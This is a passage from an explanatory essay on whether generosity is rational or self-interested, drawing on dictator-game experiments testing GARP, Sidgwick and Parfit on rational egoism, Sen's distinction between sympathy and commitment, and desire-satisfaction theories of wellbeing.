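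In 1982 Hal Varian, building on work by Sydney Afriat, showed that choices from budgets like Rosa's satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some continuous utility function that rises with both payoffs. The table gives her choices and three consistent patterns, with the chooser's points first and the stranger's second.

| Pattern | Giving a point costs 3 | Giving a point costs ⅓ | Satisfies GARP |
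|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 120, 0 | 40, 0 | Yes |
| Make the payoffs equal | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | Yes |
| Make the total as large as possible | 120, 0 | 0, 120 | Yes |
| Rosa's choices | 15, 35 | 35, 15 | No |

Like the axioms for lotteries, GARP requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another but doesn't restrict whom those choices benefit. Rosa's mistake is to be generous when giving costs her a lot and stingy when it costs her little.

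### Whether generous people choose consistently

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested 176 volunteers from university economics courses. Each volunteer divided tokens with an anonymous fellow participant under eight different budgets, including both of Rosa's, and the 34 people in the last session faced three more. Each budget provided between 40 and 100 tokens. To give the other person a point, a participant had to give up between a third of a point and 3 points, or between a quarter of a point and 4 points in the last session. A point was worth 10 cents. Participants knew that the experimenter would pick one of their decisions at random and carry it out, so they had a reason to take every decision seriously.

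When participants had to give up one point for each point the recipient got, they gave away 23% of their budgets on average, about as much as people had given in earlier experiments. They gave more tokens when they had to give up less for each point. With Rosa's budgets, they passed an average of 12.8 tokens when they gave up a third of a point for each point the recipient got, and 8 tokens when they gave up 3 points.

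Only 18 of the 176 participants violated GARP. For 14 of these, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violations. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious the others' violations were by how much a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. On this index, 1 means no shrinking and 0.95 means shrinking by 5%. Three participants scored below 0.95, the threshold for a serious violation, and the lowest score was 0.83.

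A test that nearly everyone passes may be too easy, so Andreoni and Miller checked by simulating 50,000 people who divided their tokens at random. On the eight-budget version, 78.1% of these random choosers violated the axioms, and on the longer version 94.7% did. They also built artificial participants by drawing each decision at random from real participants' decisions for that budget. Of these, 76.4% violated the axioms on the shorter version and 85.7% on the longer one. Real people had made each of these decisions, but the combined decisions were often inconsistent because they came from people with different preferences.

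Most of the real participants were both consistent and unselfish to some degree. Forty participants (22.7%) kept everything in every round, which fits the function U = s, where s is the participant's own payoff. Another 25 (14.2%) always made the payoffs equal, which fits U = min(s, o), the smaller of s and the other person's payoff, o. Eleven (6.2%) gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them, which fits U = s + o. The remaining 100 fit none of these functions exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned them to the nearest of the three, 47% of all participants were closest to the selfish one.

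Participants in the last session also made five decisions that tested for jealousy. In one of them, the participant had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, and the participant chose what every token would be worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Choosing 10 cents gave the participant $1 and the other person $13, while choosing 6 cents gave them $0.60 and $7.80. Eight of the 34 participants gave up some of their own money at least once, mostly when the other person was due to get more. A purely selfish person would not have done this either, because it only reduced both people's payments. Four of the eight still chose in a way that a single ranking could explain.

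Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational", in the economist's sense that a utility function could have produced their subjects' choices. Their evidence for this is strong, at least for economics students dividing small sums.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, set a harder test. They asked 76 students at Berkeley to make 50 decisions each by clicking on graphs of randomly chosen budgets. Only eight students never violated GARP, and all eight always kept everything for themselves. But the test was easier for selfish students, who just had to choose the same end of the budget line every time. Students who were weighing two people's payoffs had to find a point somewhere along the line, and small errors were enough to violate GARP. The result therefore doesn't show that only selfish people are fully consistent. Fisman and his colleagues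 classed 20 students as perfectly selfish, so some of the selfish students must have violated GARP too.

On the budget-shrinking index, 54 of the 76 Berkeley students scored above 0.90, and at least 34 of these were not perfectly selfish. Of 25,000 simulated random choosers facing 50 budgets, only 12 scored that high and the average was 0.60, so a high score after 50 decisions is very unlikely to be an accident. With only eight budgets, random choosers averaged 0.91. A high score after eight decisions therefore means little, and the better evidence from Andreoni and Miller's experiment is the number of participants with no violations. About three in ten of the Berkeley students still fell short of 0.90, so the results support approximate consistency for most people.

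Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated the eleven-budget version with Japanese students. In a study with small sums, 85% of 78 participants never violated GARP. In another, with sums about five times as large, 81% of 58 never did. Equal splits were less common with the larger sums, but in both studies most participants were closer to one of the unselfish patterns than to the selfish one. Participants' giving responded consistently to its price, which is evidence against some researchers' suspicion that people give money away in such experiments only because they misunderstand the rules. Misunderstanding would better explain haphazard giving.

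### Why consistency does not reveal motives

Consistent giving need not come from concern for the recipient. Xue and Ohtsubo point out that someone who automatically splits everything equally will satisfy GARP without weighing anything. Someone who follows a habit in the laboratory that serves her well in everyday life may do the same.

An egoist may prefer an explanation that Andreoni himself developed in 1990, in his theory of warm-glow giving. A donor's utility, on this theory, has the form

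U = u(x, G, g),

where x is the money she keeps, G is the total that a charity receives and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares how much the charity gets but not who provides it, so g makes no difference to her apart from its effect on G. Someone who gives only for the warm glow of having given cares about g and is indifferent to G. Andreoni thought that many donors care about both.

These motives lead to different choices if someone else starts to pay. Suppose a donor gives £100 a year to a hospital, and the government then taxes her £30 more and gives it to the same hospital. If she is a pure altruist, she will reduce her gift to £70, because that leaves both her and the hospital with what they had before. If she also enjoys giving, she will normally reduce her gift by less than £30, because a gift of £70 provides less of that enjoyment.

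Andreoni and Miller's experiment did not include such a comparison. Every extra point the other person received from a participant's decision was also an extra point the participant had given. One participant might care about the other person's payoff, while another participant cares only about her own pleasure. If the second participant's pleasure depends on s and o in the same way as the first's utility, they will divide the tokens identically in every round. Both will satisfy GARP, and the same function will represent both sets of choices.

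The participants who kept everything are just as hard to interpret. Some may have wanted the money for a sick parent or a favourite charity, and their choices would still fit U = s. Economists who call these participants selfish are describing how they divided the tokens, not their motives.

Even evidence that a donor cares about g, her own contribution, would not prove that she seeks pleasure, because she may want to do her share for its own sake. Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment allows for this motive. To separate such motives, psychologists need experiments like Batson's, which vary the helpers' own rewards independently of the benefit to the person in need.

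### Self-interest as an approximation

Many economists would accept this and reply that self-interest is still a useful assumption in some markets. Wicksteed defended the separate study of economic motives by comparing it to the theory of projectiles. A physicist calculating the path of a shell may assume that gravity is constant, which is slightly false but makes no noticeable difference. She may also ignore air resistance, which can make a large difference. Her calculation is still useful because gravity acts fully on the shell with or without air, and she can add the effect of the air later.

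Robbins similarly called Economic Man, the figure who cares only about money and himself, a "first approximation". He thought economists could drop him before they reached their final conclusions. Suppose a government pays a small subsidy to the producers of some good. Economists predict that output will tend to rise, but this prediction doesn't require that producers care only about money. If they were previously in balance, given everything they cared about, and they care somewhat about money, the subsidy will tip the balance towards producing more.

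The approximation works best where people with different final goals have reason to act alike. In a large anonymous market for wheat, a farmer who sells below the going price helps a buyer he knows nothing about. A selfish farmer won't do this, and neither will one saving to build a school. Robbins's example is a trustee, who must get the best terms he can because he is managing the money for someone else. An economist can predict how all three sellers will behave by assuming that they want the highest price, but a correct prediction isn't evidence of what they want the money for.

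The assumption of self-interest predicts behavior less well when people deal with each other personally or choose whether to give. It implies that nobody in Andreoni and Miller's experiment would pass any tokens when each point they gave up gave another participant one point, but on average participants gave away nearly a quarter of their tokens. This average was also a poor guide to individuals, since some gave nothing and others gave half.

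Motives may also fail to combine as Wicksteed's comparison requires. A blow that would send a hockey ball 100 feet north in a second leaves it 100 feet further north than it would otherwise have been, whatever other blows it receives. Payment does not always add to other motives in this way. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. An economist who considered only the financial incentive would have predicted that fewer would. Perhaps the parents had felt obliged to be punctual and now felt that they were paying for extra time.

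### The case for rational egoism

A rational egoist can accept all of these findings. The participants who gave money away may have been consistent, and may even have wanted the other person to have it for that person's own sake, but the egoist thinks they lacked a good enough reason to give it. The weak form of rational egoism holds only that it is always rational to do what is best for oneself, so generosity may be rational too. The strong form adds that it is irrational to do anything else, and only this form implies that a rational agent must serve its own interests.

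Even the strong form does not require people to think about themselves all the time. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which contains the classic discussion of egoism, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people who pursue pleasure too single-mindedly tend not to find it.

Derek Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her and she would be even worse off. A rational egoist should therefore advise Kate to keep the quality of her books as one of her final goals. Her utility function will then rank some outcomes above others that would be better for her, so an egoist can have reason to recommend a utility function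 that does not measure the agent's own good.

Sidgwick's main argument for egoism starts from the separateness of persons. Each of us has one life to live, and we are concerned with how it goes in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick regarded this difference between oneself and others as real and fundamental, and he did not see how anyone could prove it irrelevant to what a person ultimately has reason to do. He also thought that common sense partly supports egoism. People may well ask Maria why she gave away £5,000, but nobody asks Tom for a further reason when he says he took a job because it was best for him.

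Sidgwick considered how a utilitarian like himself might try to convert an egoist. If the egoist claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, the utilitarian can answer that a stranger's equal happiness is equally good from that point of view. But the egoist can instead claim only that he ought to pursue his own happiness and that everyone else ought to pursue theirs, and then the utilitarian's argument lacks the premise it needs.

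Sidgwick therefore had two principles that both seemed self-evident but that conflict whenever doing good leaves the agent worse off. Edgeworth reported this conclusion in 1881 and called the two principles "irreconcilable, unless indeed by religion". If God rewarded every sacrifice, for example, the same action would always satisfy both.

This conclusion gives little support to the strong form of egoism. If the utilitarian principle has as much authority as the egoistic one, Maria is following a rational principle when she pays for the operation. To show that she is irrational, an egoist has to explain why the egoistic principle should take priority.

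### Parfit's objection

Sidgwick also noticed a difficulty for egoism that Parfit later developed into a major objection. Egoists tell people to give equal weight to every part of their lives. Suppose Tom can give up 2 units of wellbeing this year to gain 5 when he is seventy. The egoist says he should, even if he now cares very little about his old age. Tom may ask why he should suffer now for the sake of the person he will be in forty years. The egoist will answer that coming later does not make a benefit smaller.

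Now suppose Maria can give up 2 units so that a stranger gains 5. A utilitarian will tell her that a benefit is no smaller because it goes to someone else. The egoist has to reject this argument, even though he has just used a very similar one on Tom.

The egoist also faces an objection from defenders of what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, which holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she cares about now. The egoist replies to the utilitarian that reasons depend on whose point of view one takes. A defender of the present-aim theory can accept this and add that reasons also depend on when one takes it. If it can matter that a benefit will go to someone else, the defender can ask why it can't also matter that the benefit will come later.

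| Theory | Can it be rational to favour oneself over others? | Can it be rational to favour one's present aims over one's future good? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | No |
| Rational egoism | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

The egoist can treat persons and times differently without contradicting himself. But the considerations that support one half of his view tend to undermine the other half, so he needs an independent reason for treating them differently.

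Parfit also questioned whether the strong form is plausible in particular cases. In one, he imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. He knows all the relevant facts and is thinking clearly, and if he let them die he would feel no remorse and would have a life well worth living. The strong egoist must call this choice irrational. Parfit saw no reason to think the desire to save these people is less rational than a bias in one's own favour.

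### The egoist's best answer

The egoist can reply that people are compensated for sacrifices they make for their own future, but not for sacrifices they make for others. If Tom gives up 2 units to save for his old age, he later gains 5 himself. When Maria gives up 2 units, the 5 go to someone else, and nothing makes up for her loss. The philosopher David Brink developed this defence in a 1992 essay on Sidgwick. It has some support, because a person needs time to deliberate and act, and many of her projects take years. It is therefore natural to think that reasons belong to the whole person rather than to the person as she is at one moment.

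Parfit would question how much it matters that Tom now and Tom at seventy are the same person. He argued that what matters is the memories, intentions and character traits that connect them. These connections come in degrees, and many may fade over forty years. If they do, Tom may reasonably care somewhat less about himself at seventy than about himself next year, and the egoist's demand for equal concern fails. An egoist who thinks that personal identity is all or nothing will reject this argument, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

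Even if the egoist is right about personal identity, his answer does not show that Maria is irrational. The lack of compensation is a strong objection to forcing a loss on someone for other people's benefit, but Maria accepts her loss willingly. She knows she will not get the £5,000 back in any form, and she wants the stranger to live. To show that she is mistaken, the egoist would have to assume that nobody has enough reason to accept a loss without compensation, which is the claim he set out to defend. His answer may explain why Tom should care about himself at seventy even when he doesn't feel like it, but it gives Maria no reason to stop caring about the stranger.

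## Whether acting on one's own goals is self-interest

Someone can still call Maria selfish while accepting that she wants the stranger to live for his own sake and that she is rational to pay for his operation. Like Tom, she got what she wanted: she spent the £5,000 on the operation, and would have bought the holiday if she had wanted it more. On this argument, all agents serve themselves because they all act on their own goals.

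### Whose desire it is and what it is about

The philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised this argument in his 1958 essay *Psychological Egoism*. The argument starts from the truism that all my motives and desires are mine. Feinberg points out that this implies nothing about what my desires aim at, because a tautology cannot entail a factual claim. Maria would act on her own motives whether she were a saint, a miser or a vandal, but of the three, only the miser might aim solely at her own good.

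The word "my" can indicate who has a desire or what the desire is about. If Maria's house is full of portraits, they are hers because she owns them, but that doesn't mean they all depict her. Likewise, her desire for the stranger's recovery is hers, but it is about him. Moran (2025) argues in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that Butler's case against the dominance of self-love depends on the same distinction between a desire's object and its subject, the person who has it.

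The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trivial version of psychological egoism, on which every action is selfish if the agent most wanted to do it. In its example, one soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him, and another pushes someone else onto it to save himself. On the trivial version they are equally selfish, since each does what he most desires. An egoist who accepts this still needs a word for the difference between them, and people can then argue about whether everyone is selfish in that sense. The trivial version also gives no basis for predicting what soldiers will do. The economist Amartya Sen calls this approach "definitional egoism" and observes that it requires only internal consistency, which generous people can achieve too.

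### Three assumptions about the self

Economists who describe people as self-interested often combine several assumptions. Sen separated three of them in 1985, using "welfare" for wellbeing:

- Self-centred welfare: how well off a person is depends on what she consumes and on other facts about her own life, and not on how anyone else fares.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
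- Self-goal choice: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

In *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Osmani treats each assumption as an answer to a separate question: what does my welfare depend on, what are my goals, and what do my choices depend on? Four examples show that someone can give the selfish answer to one question without giving it to the others.

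A miser enjoys only what he owns, wants only his own enjoyment and acts accordingly, so all three assumptions are true of him. (They are not true of every miser. One who starves himself to keep his gold intact has a goal other than his own welfare, though nobody would call him generous.)

A mother lies awake because her son has toothache. Her welfare depends on his, so it is not self-centred. She may take him to the dentist just to get some sleep, in which case she has only the self-welfare goal, or she may want his pain to stop even if she could sleep through it. In both cases she is acting on a goal of her own.

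A donor gives money to house families after a flood. She expects no satisfaction from giving and will never hear what happens to the families. What happens to them doesn't affect how she feels, so her welfare may well be self-centred, unless getting what one wants is good for a person in itself. But her own welfare is not her only goal. She also wants the families to have homes, and she acts on that goal when she gives.

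Finally, a trustee manages money for a client who wants to restore a steam railway. The trustee thinks the railway is a waste of money, and his mood will not depend on whether it ever runs. He earns the same fee whatever he does, and nobody checks his work, but he still spends a free afternoon finding a cheaper boiler. He appears to violate self-goal choice if restoring the railway is only his client's goal, but he may satisfy it if his own goal is to be a conscientious trustee.

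| Agent | Self-centred welfare | Self-welfare goal | Self-goal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miser | True | True | True |
| Mother | False | Depends on her aim | True |
| Donor | True, if only feelings count | False | True |
| Trustee | True, if only feelings count | False | Disputed |

Self-interest corresponds to Sen's self-welfare goal, which means that a person's only goal is their own welfare. The argument from ownership starts from self-goal choice, the premise that people act on their own goals, and concludes that everyone's only goal is their own welfare. The donor is a counterexample because she acts on her own goals, and one of them is other people's welfare.

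The mother's case shows why economists can add altruism to a model without giving up self-interest. Gary Becker did this by letting a person's utility depend on other people's consumption. According to Osmani, Becker dropped only the assumption of self-centred welfare. A parent in his model still aims to maximise her own welfare, which depends partly on her child's. Her utility function might look like the one Edgeworth wrote for a sympathetic bargainer, P + λΠ, but we cannot tell from the formula whether she wants her child's pleasure for its own sake or for its effect on her.

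### Two boys and two apples

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two ways concern for others can influence people. If hearing about torture makes you ill, that is sympathy, because your own welfare depends on someone else's. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

He illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken if he had chosen first. A says, "The small one, of course." B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

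B's reply would be a good one if A had been speaking from sympathy. Suppose A would get 5 units of pleasure from the large apple and 3 from the small one, while B, who is hungrier, would get 10 and 4. Suppose also that B's pleasure raises A's welfare by half as much. A's welfare would then be 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if he took the large apple and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 if he took the small one. He would therefore choose the small apple, and would be just as well off if B took the large one without asking.

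Sen infers from A's anger that A would probably have taken the small apple out of commitment. Perhaps A believes that whoever chooses first should leave the better one. Following this rule would have given him 2 fewer units of pleasure, which he was willing to accept. But he expected B to follow it too, in which case A would have had the large apple.

The story is better as an illustration than as evidence. A might have offered B the choice as a tactic, expecting B's good manners to leave A the large apple, and A might be lying about what he would have done. In a later chapter on the example, Peacock interprets A as following a norm and explains why Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the example demonstrates commitment at all.

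Sen described behaviour based on sympathy as "in an important sense egoistic", because sympathetic people are pleased by others' pleasure and may pursue their own utility by helping. This seems unfair to the mother who simply wants her son's pain to stop. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, finds that Sen uses the word in two ways. Sympathy is primarily a feeling, and someone can have it without doing anything, as when we are glad to hear that a friend has recovered. An *action* based on sympathy, on Peacock's reading, has to meet three conditions:

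1. It makes another person better off.
2. It makes the agent better off too.
3. The agent does it in order to become better off and would not do it otherwise.

The third condition makes the action egoistic. A mother who is distressed by her son's pain does not meet it if she would take him to the dentist even if doing so brought her no relief. Although she feels sympathy, her motive is closer to commitment.

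Peacock also argues that sympathy, as Sen defines it, requires knowledge. Sympathy relates one person's welfare to another's actual welfare, so a pleasant feeling based on a mistake does not qualify. In outcome B, the stranger is dead but Maria believes he is alive, so her contentment is not, strictly speaking, sympathy.

Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring less personal welfare than some available alternative. This is too narrow, because people sometimes expect to benefit from doing what they would have done anyway. Suppose the flood donor learns that her employer rewards every gift with a bonus larger than the gift itself. Under Sen's broader definition, her choice is still a committed one if she would have given even if she had expected it to leave her worse off than some alternative. Peacock concludes that commitment is compatible with any expectation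 about one's own welfare and depends instead on the reason for the choice. Showing that the agent gained is therefore not enough to refute a claim of commitment.

### Acting on goals that are not one's own

The flood donor's commitment conflicts only with the self-welfare goal. Sen also makes the much more surprising claim that people sometimes violate self-goal choice. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) writes that one can follow "rules of behavior that go beyond the pursuit of one's own goals", even when those goals include concern for others. He adds that living in a society gives people possible reasons to consider other people's goals as well as their own.

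Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when the man beside him asks him to lower the shade, because the glare makes it hard to play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that his neighbour would do better to read the news, but he lowers the shade anyway. Sen sees nothing irrational or mysterious in this, though the passenger is helping with a goal that he does not share and rather disapproves of.

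Sen's claim also matters when unselfish people with different goals get in each other's way. Suppose two directors run relief agencies in neighbouring valleys. Each wants to house as many families as possible in his own valley and gains nothing personally. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to lend his spare trucks to the other agency. The table gives the number of families housed, with the northern valley first.

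| | South lends | South keeps |
|---|---|---|
| North lends | 3,000, 3,000 | 1,000, 4,000 |
| North keeps | 4,000, 1,000 | 2,000, 2,000 |

If the southern director lends his trucks, the northern director houses 4,000 families by keeping his own and 3,000 by lending them. If the southern director keeps his, the northern director houses 2,000 by keeping his own and 1,000 by lending them. So the northern director always serves his own goal better by keeping his trucks, and the same is true of the southern director. If both act on their own goals, they house 2,000 families each, whereas they would house 3,000 each if both followed a rule of lending.

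This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of individually sensible choices that lead to a worse result for everyone. Neither director is selfish, though people often take the dilemma as a lesson about selfishness. They get the worse result because each pursues his own goal, whatever it is, and they could avoid it if both were willing to limit that pursuit to follow a rule. Sen stresses that people who cooperate in this way satisfy their own true preferences better than people who pursue those preferences directly.

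### Pettit's objection

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts part of Sen's view. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), he distinguishes goal-modifying commitment from goal-displacing commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, other people's aims lead someone to change her own. She might come to care about her neighbour's garden, for instance, and water it because she wants it to do well. In goal-displacing commitment, she would act on her neighbour's goal without making it her own. Pettit finds the first kind familiar and important, but he thinks the second makes no sense.

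His reason comes from the way we ordinarily explain intentional actions, by citing what the person was trying to achieve and what she believed about how to achieve it. If the passenger lowers the shade on purpose, he must be trying to achieve something, perhaps to let his neighbour play, to be polite or to avoid an argument. Whichever it is, it moved him to act, so it is one of his goals. If no goal of his were involved, it would be hard to see why lowering the shade counted as his action rather than something that happened to his arm.

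In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If the motive for a committed action comes from outside the agent, the action does not express her agency, but if the motive comes from inside, the commitment has not displaced her goals. Cudd tries to resolve the dilemma with a broader theory of agency that also allows for what she calls tacit commitment.

Sen replies that Pettit assumes what he needs to prove, that whatever influences a deliberate choice must be a goal. People also have rules that limit how they pursue their goals. The passenger may want to sit in the sun but accept that he should not insist on it when someone asks politely. He has not acquired the goal of helping people play computer games. Sen admits that we could describe the passenger's behaviour *as if* he were maximising some function that gives weight to lowering the shade. But as Peacock explains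 in *Conclusion*, Sen refuses to infer a goal from every choice, whether the agent's own welfare or anything else.

We can test this reply by asking what else the passenger would do if he had the goal in question. Someone who wanted his neighbour to enjoy the game would have some reason to lend him a charger without being asked, and would be sorry if the computer crashed. The passenger may have no such reason or regret, so the neighbour's goal has probably not become his. Nor does he seem to have the goal of bringing about as much politeness as possible, since he does not look for seats next to people who dislike the sun. He just does not refuse a reasonable request, which fits a limit on his conduct better than a result he is trying to bring about. The trustee can also lack his client's goal. He looks for a cheaper boiler because that is his job, but he would not mind if she gave up the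 railway and bought a yacht.

Pettit could still call "acting as a decent passenger should" a goal. In a broad sense, any consideration that moves an agent to act intentionally is one of that agent's goals. Self-goal choice is then true of everyone, but hardly more informative than Feinberg's truism. If "goal" instead means a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, self-goal choice is a more substantive claim, and Sen's examples give good reason to doubt it. Neither usage supports egoism, because Pettit's goal-modifying commitments can be as unselfish as Sen's rules.

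### Whether commitment goes against preference

Sen calls committed choice "counter-preferential". This seems to conflict with decision theory, because an agent who chooses against her preferences does not maximise a utility function that represents them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the apparent conflict comes from how Sen uses the word "preference". Hausman proposes that preferences are total comparative evaluations, which take account of manners, promises and duties as well as taste. On this definition, Boy A prefers to take the small apple if he would do so out of politeness after considering everything, even though he likes large apples better.

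In Hausman's usage, commitment can conflict with what a person would enjoy or benefit from, but not with what she prefers. This removes much of his apparent conflict with Sen. According to Peacock, Sen holds that commitment invalidates the assumption that the option someone chooses is at least as good for her as the alternatives. Many economists make that assumption, but neither Hausman's definition of preference nor the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms include it. A utility function can therefore represent the trustee's choice of boiler even if no one has settled whether the railway is "really" one of his goals.

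Sen's remaining objection is that a single ranking contains too little information. Economists have used the same ranking to describe a person's interests, welfare, view of what she ought to do and actual choices, although these can differ. Sen proposes that people have several rankings and also a ranking of those rankings, which he calls a meta-ranking. A might rank the apples once by taste and again by manners, and wish he acted on manners more often. This is a useful addition to a theory of how people make up their minds. It is compatible with Hausman's proposal, because after comparing his rankings A still has to decide which apple to take, all things considered.

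A preference can reflect every consideration only if outcomes include more than who ends up with what. A gets the small apple whether he takes it himself or B leaves it for him, but he would be content in the first case and is angry in the second. Sen calls the bare result (A has the small apple, B the large one) a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process that led to it a comprehensive outcome. If A ranks comprehensive outcomes, he can consistently prefer getting the small apple by his own choice to getting it because B grabbed the large one. Emily's mugs illustrate the same point, and here too we should have some evidence besides A's anger that he cares how people divide things.

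### What game theorists mean by "self-interested"

Game theorists sometimes call agents "self-interested" merely because they have goals of their own. In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, slides for their online course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain that self-interested agents need not want to harm others or care only about themselves. An agent is self-interested in their sense if it has "its own description of states of the world that it likes" and acts on it. They then use utility functions to quantify these preferences, and equate rationality with maximising expected utility.

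This definition is close to self-goal choice and does not mention the agent's welfare. Maria, the flood donor, both relief directors and the soldier who throws himself on the grenade all satisfy it. The usage is harmless within the course, since Jackson and colleagues say plainly what they mean. But someone who hears only that "game theory assumes self-interested agents" will naturally take the phrase in its ordinary sense.

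The misunderstanding can lead to two opposite errors. One is to think that a theorem about self-interested agents does not apply to charities or devoted parents. It can apply to the relief directors, for example, because each has a fixed goal and acts on it. The other is to read the numbers in a game's table as money, years in prison or, here, families housed, and conclude that any rational player must keep the trucks. That follows only if the numbers also represent the players' utilities.

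Suppose both directors cared equally about families in both valleys. Each would then rank the results by the total number of families housed, which is 6,000 if both lend, 5,000 if only one does and 4,000 if neither does. Lending would serve each director's goal better whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma. Only the directors' goals would have changed, and in the game theorist's sense they would be exactly as self-interested as before. To predict what they will do, we need to know what each of them cares about, not just that they are self-interested in this sense.

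## Whether getting what one wants is good for oneself

The flood donor gets what she wanted when her money houses a family, though she never hears of it. If getting what one wants is good for a person in itself, this benefits her. Maria also benefits in outcome A, where the stranger lives but she believes he died. An egoist who takes this view can admit that Maria wants the stranger to live for his own sake and still say that her choice serves her own good, because her good consists in getting what she wants.

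This view of wellbeing is the desire-satisfaction theory. In its simplest form, as the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, what is good in itself for a person is that her desires come true, and what is bad for her is that they do not. Most defenders add that stronger desires count for more. A desire can come true without making the person feel content, as in outcome A.

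Harsanyi defends a theory of this kind. He argues that friendship is good for us because we want it, and that it would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who had no wish for company, even if they understood that friends can be useful. To allow for mistakes, he defines a person's interests by her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A patient with pneumonia may ask for the wrong medicine, but his informed preference is for the one that works. This definition also deals with Broome's toothbrush example, since Broome would have preferred gentler brushing if he had known what his dentist knew.

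With this theory, the egoist can offer a new argument:

1. A rational agent's utility function represents her preferences.
2. One outcome is better for an agent than another if and only if she would prefer it if she were fully informed.
3. So a fully informed rational agent who maximises her utility does what is best for herself.

This argument does not equivocate. If premise 2 is true, even a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades does what is best for herself.

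The conclusion is only about what the soldier's choice does for her, not what she is trying to achieve. Her final goal is that her comrades survive, so she does not act from self-interest. If someone's only final goal were her own wellbeing, and wellbeing were just getting what one wants, she would have no definite goal until she wanted something else. But it would still be strange if nobody could knowingly do what is worse for herself, and many philosophers have rejected premise 2 for that reason.

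### Overvold's objection

Overvold (1980) argued in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* that premise 2 makes self-sacrifice logically impossible. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the agent does it voluntarily, knows what she will lose by it, and ends up worse off than she could have been. If she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do. If she is also fully informed, then by premise 2 what she most wants is best for her, so the act can't leave her worse off than she could have been.

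Overvold gives the example of a father who wants more than anything that his four sons attend an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself, making it look like an accident, and his sons graduate and lead happy lives. Most people would say that he gave up his own good for theirs, but premise 2 implies that he gave up nothing.

Richard Brandt, who had defended the theory Overvold attacked, accepted the objection. James Griffin, Stephen Darwall and Thomas Carson also agreed with it, and *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy* (1991) calls it "devastating".

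A defender of premise 2 might answer that people sometimes act from duty, against their strongest desire. Overvold anticipated this reply and used "want" for any motive, including the sense of duty. Preference in decision theory is equally broad, at least on Hausman's definition, so anyone who wants to connect wellbeing with utility has to accept Overvold's usage.

### Counting desires within a life

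Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, defends the desire theory by changing how it ranks lives. Premise 2 ranks whole lives by asking which one the person prefers. Heathwood would instead look inside each life, add up the desires that come true in it, weighted by their strength, and subtract the ones that don't. Suppose the father's two possible lives contain the following amounts of satisfaction and frustration (the numbers are only an illustration):

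| | He dies, and his sons go to college | He lives, and they do not |
|---|---|---|
| His desire for their education | +100 | −60 |
| All his other desires | −20 | +300 |
| Balance | +80 | +240 |

If he lives, he will regret for some years that his sons missed college, but he will get over it and have decades of other satisfactions. Living is therefore better for him, and he makes a real sacrifice by knowingly choosing to die so that they can go. He prefers this because, when he chooses, he cares more about his sons than about desires he will have later.

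Heathwood argues that a person who vividly understands which life would satisfy more of her desires need not prefer that life. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she would enjoy luxury while everyone else was miserable, and she would not mind their misery. In the other, she would toil and hate it while everyone else flourished, and she would not care that they did. The life of luxury would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the life of toil because she is benevolent now.

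On premise 2, the same life could be the best one for someone on Monday and second best on Friday, because her preferences between whole lives can change. Heathwood's version also avoids this problem, since the balance of satisfaction in a whole life doesn't change in this way.

Heathwood describes a difficulty for his own version in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020). A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of your desires than your present one. He suspects that very few people with a decent life would even consider the offer, and it is not obvious that they would be foolish to refuse.

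If Heathwood is right, the egoist's argument fails, though the desire theory can still be true. The father's utility function would assign a higher number to the life that is worse for him, so premise 2 would be false.

### The stranger who recovers unseen

Overvold's objection concerns which of two lives is better overall, whereas Derek Parfit asked whether a particular satisfied desire does a person any good at all. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit ever hearing of it. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

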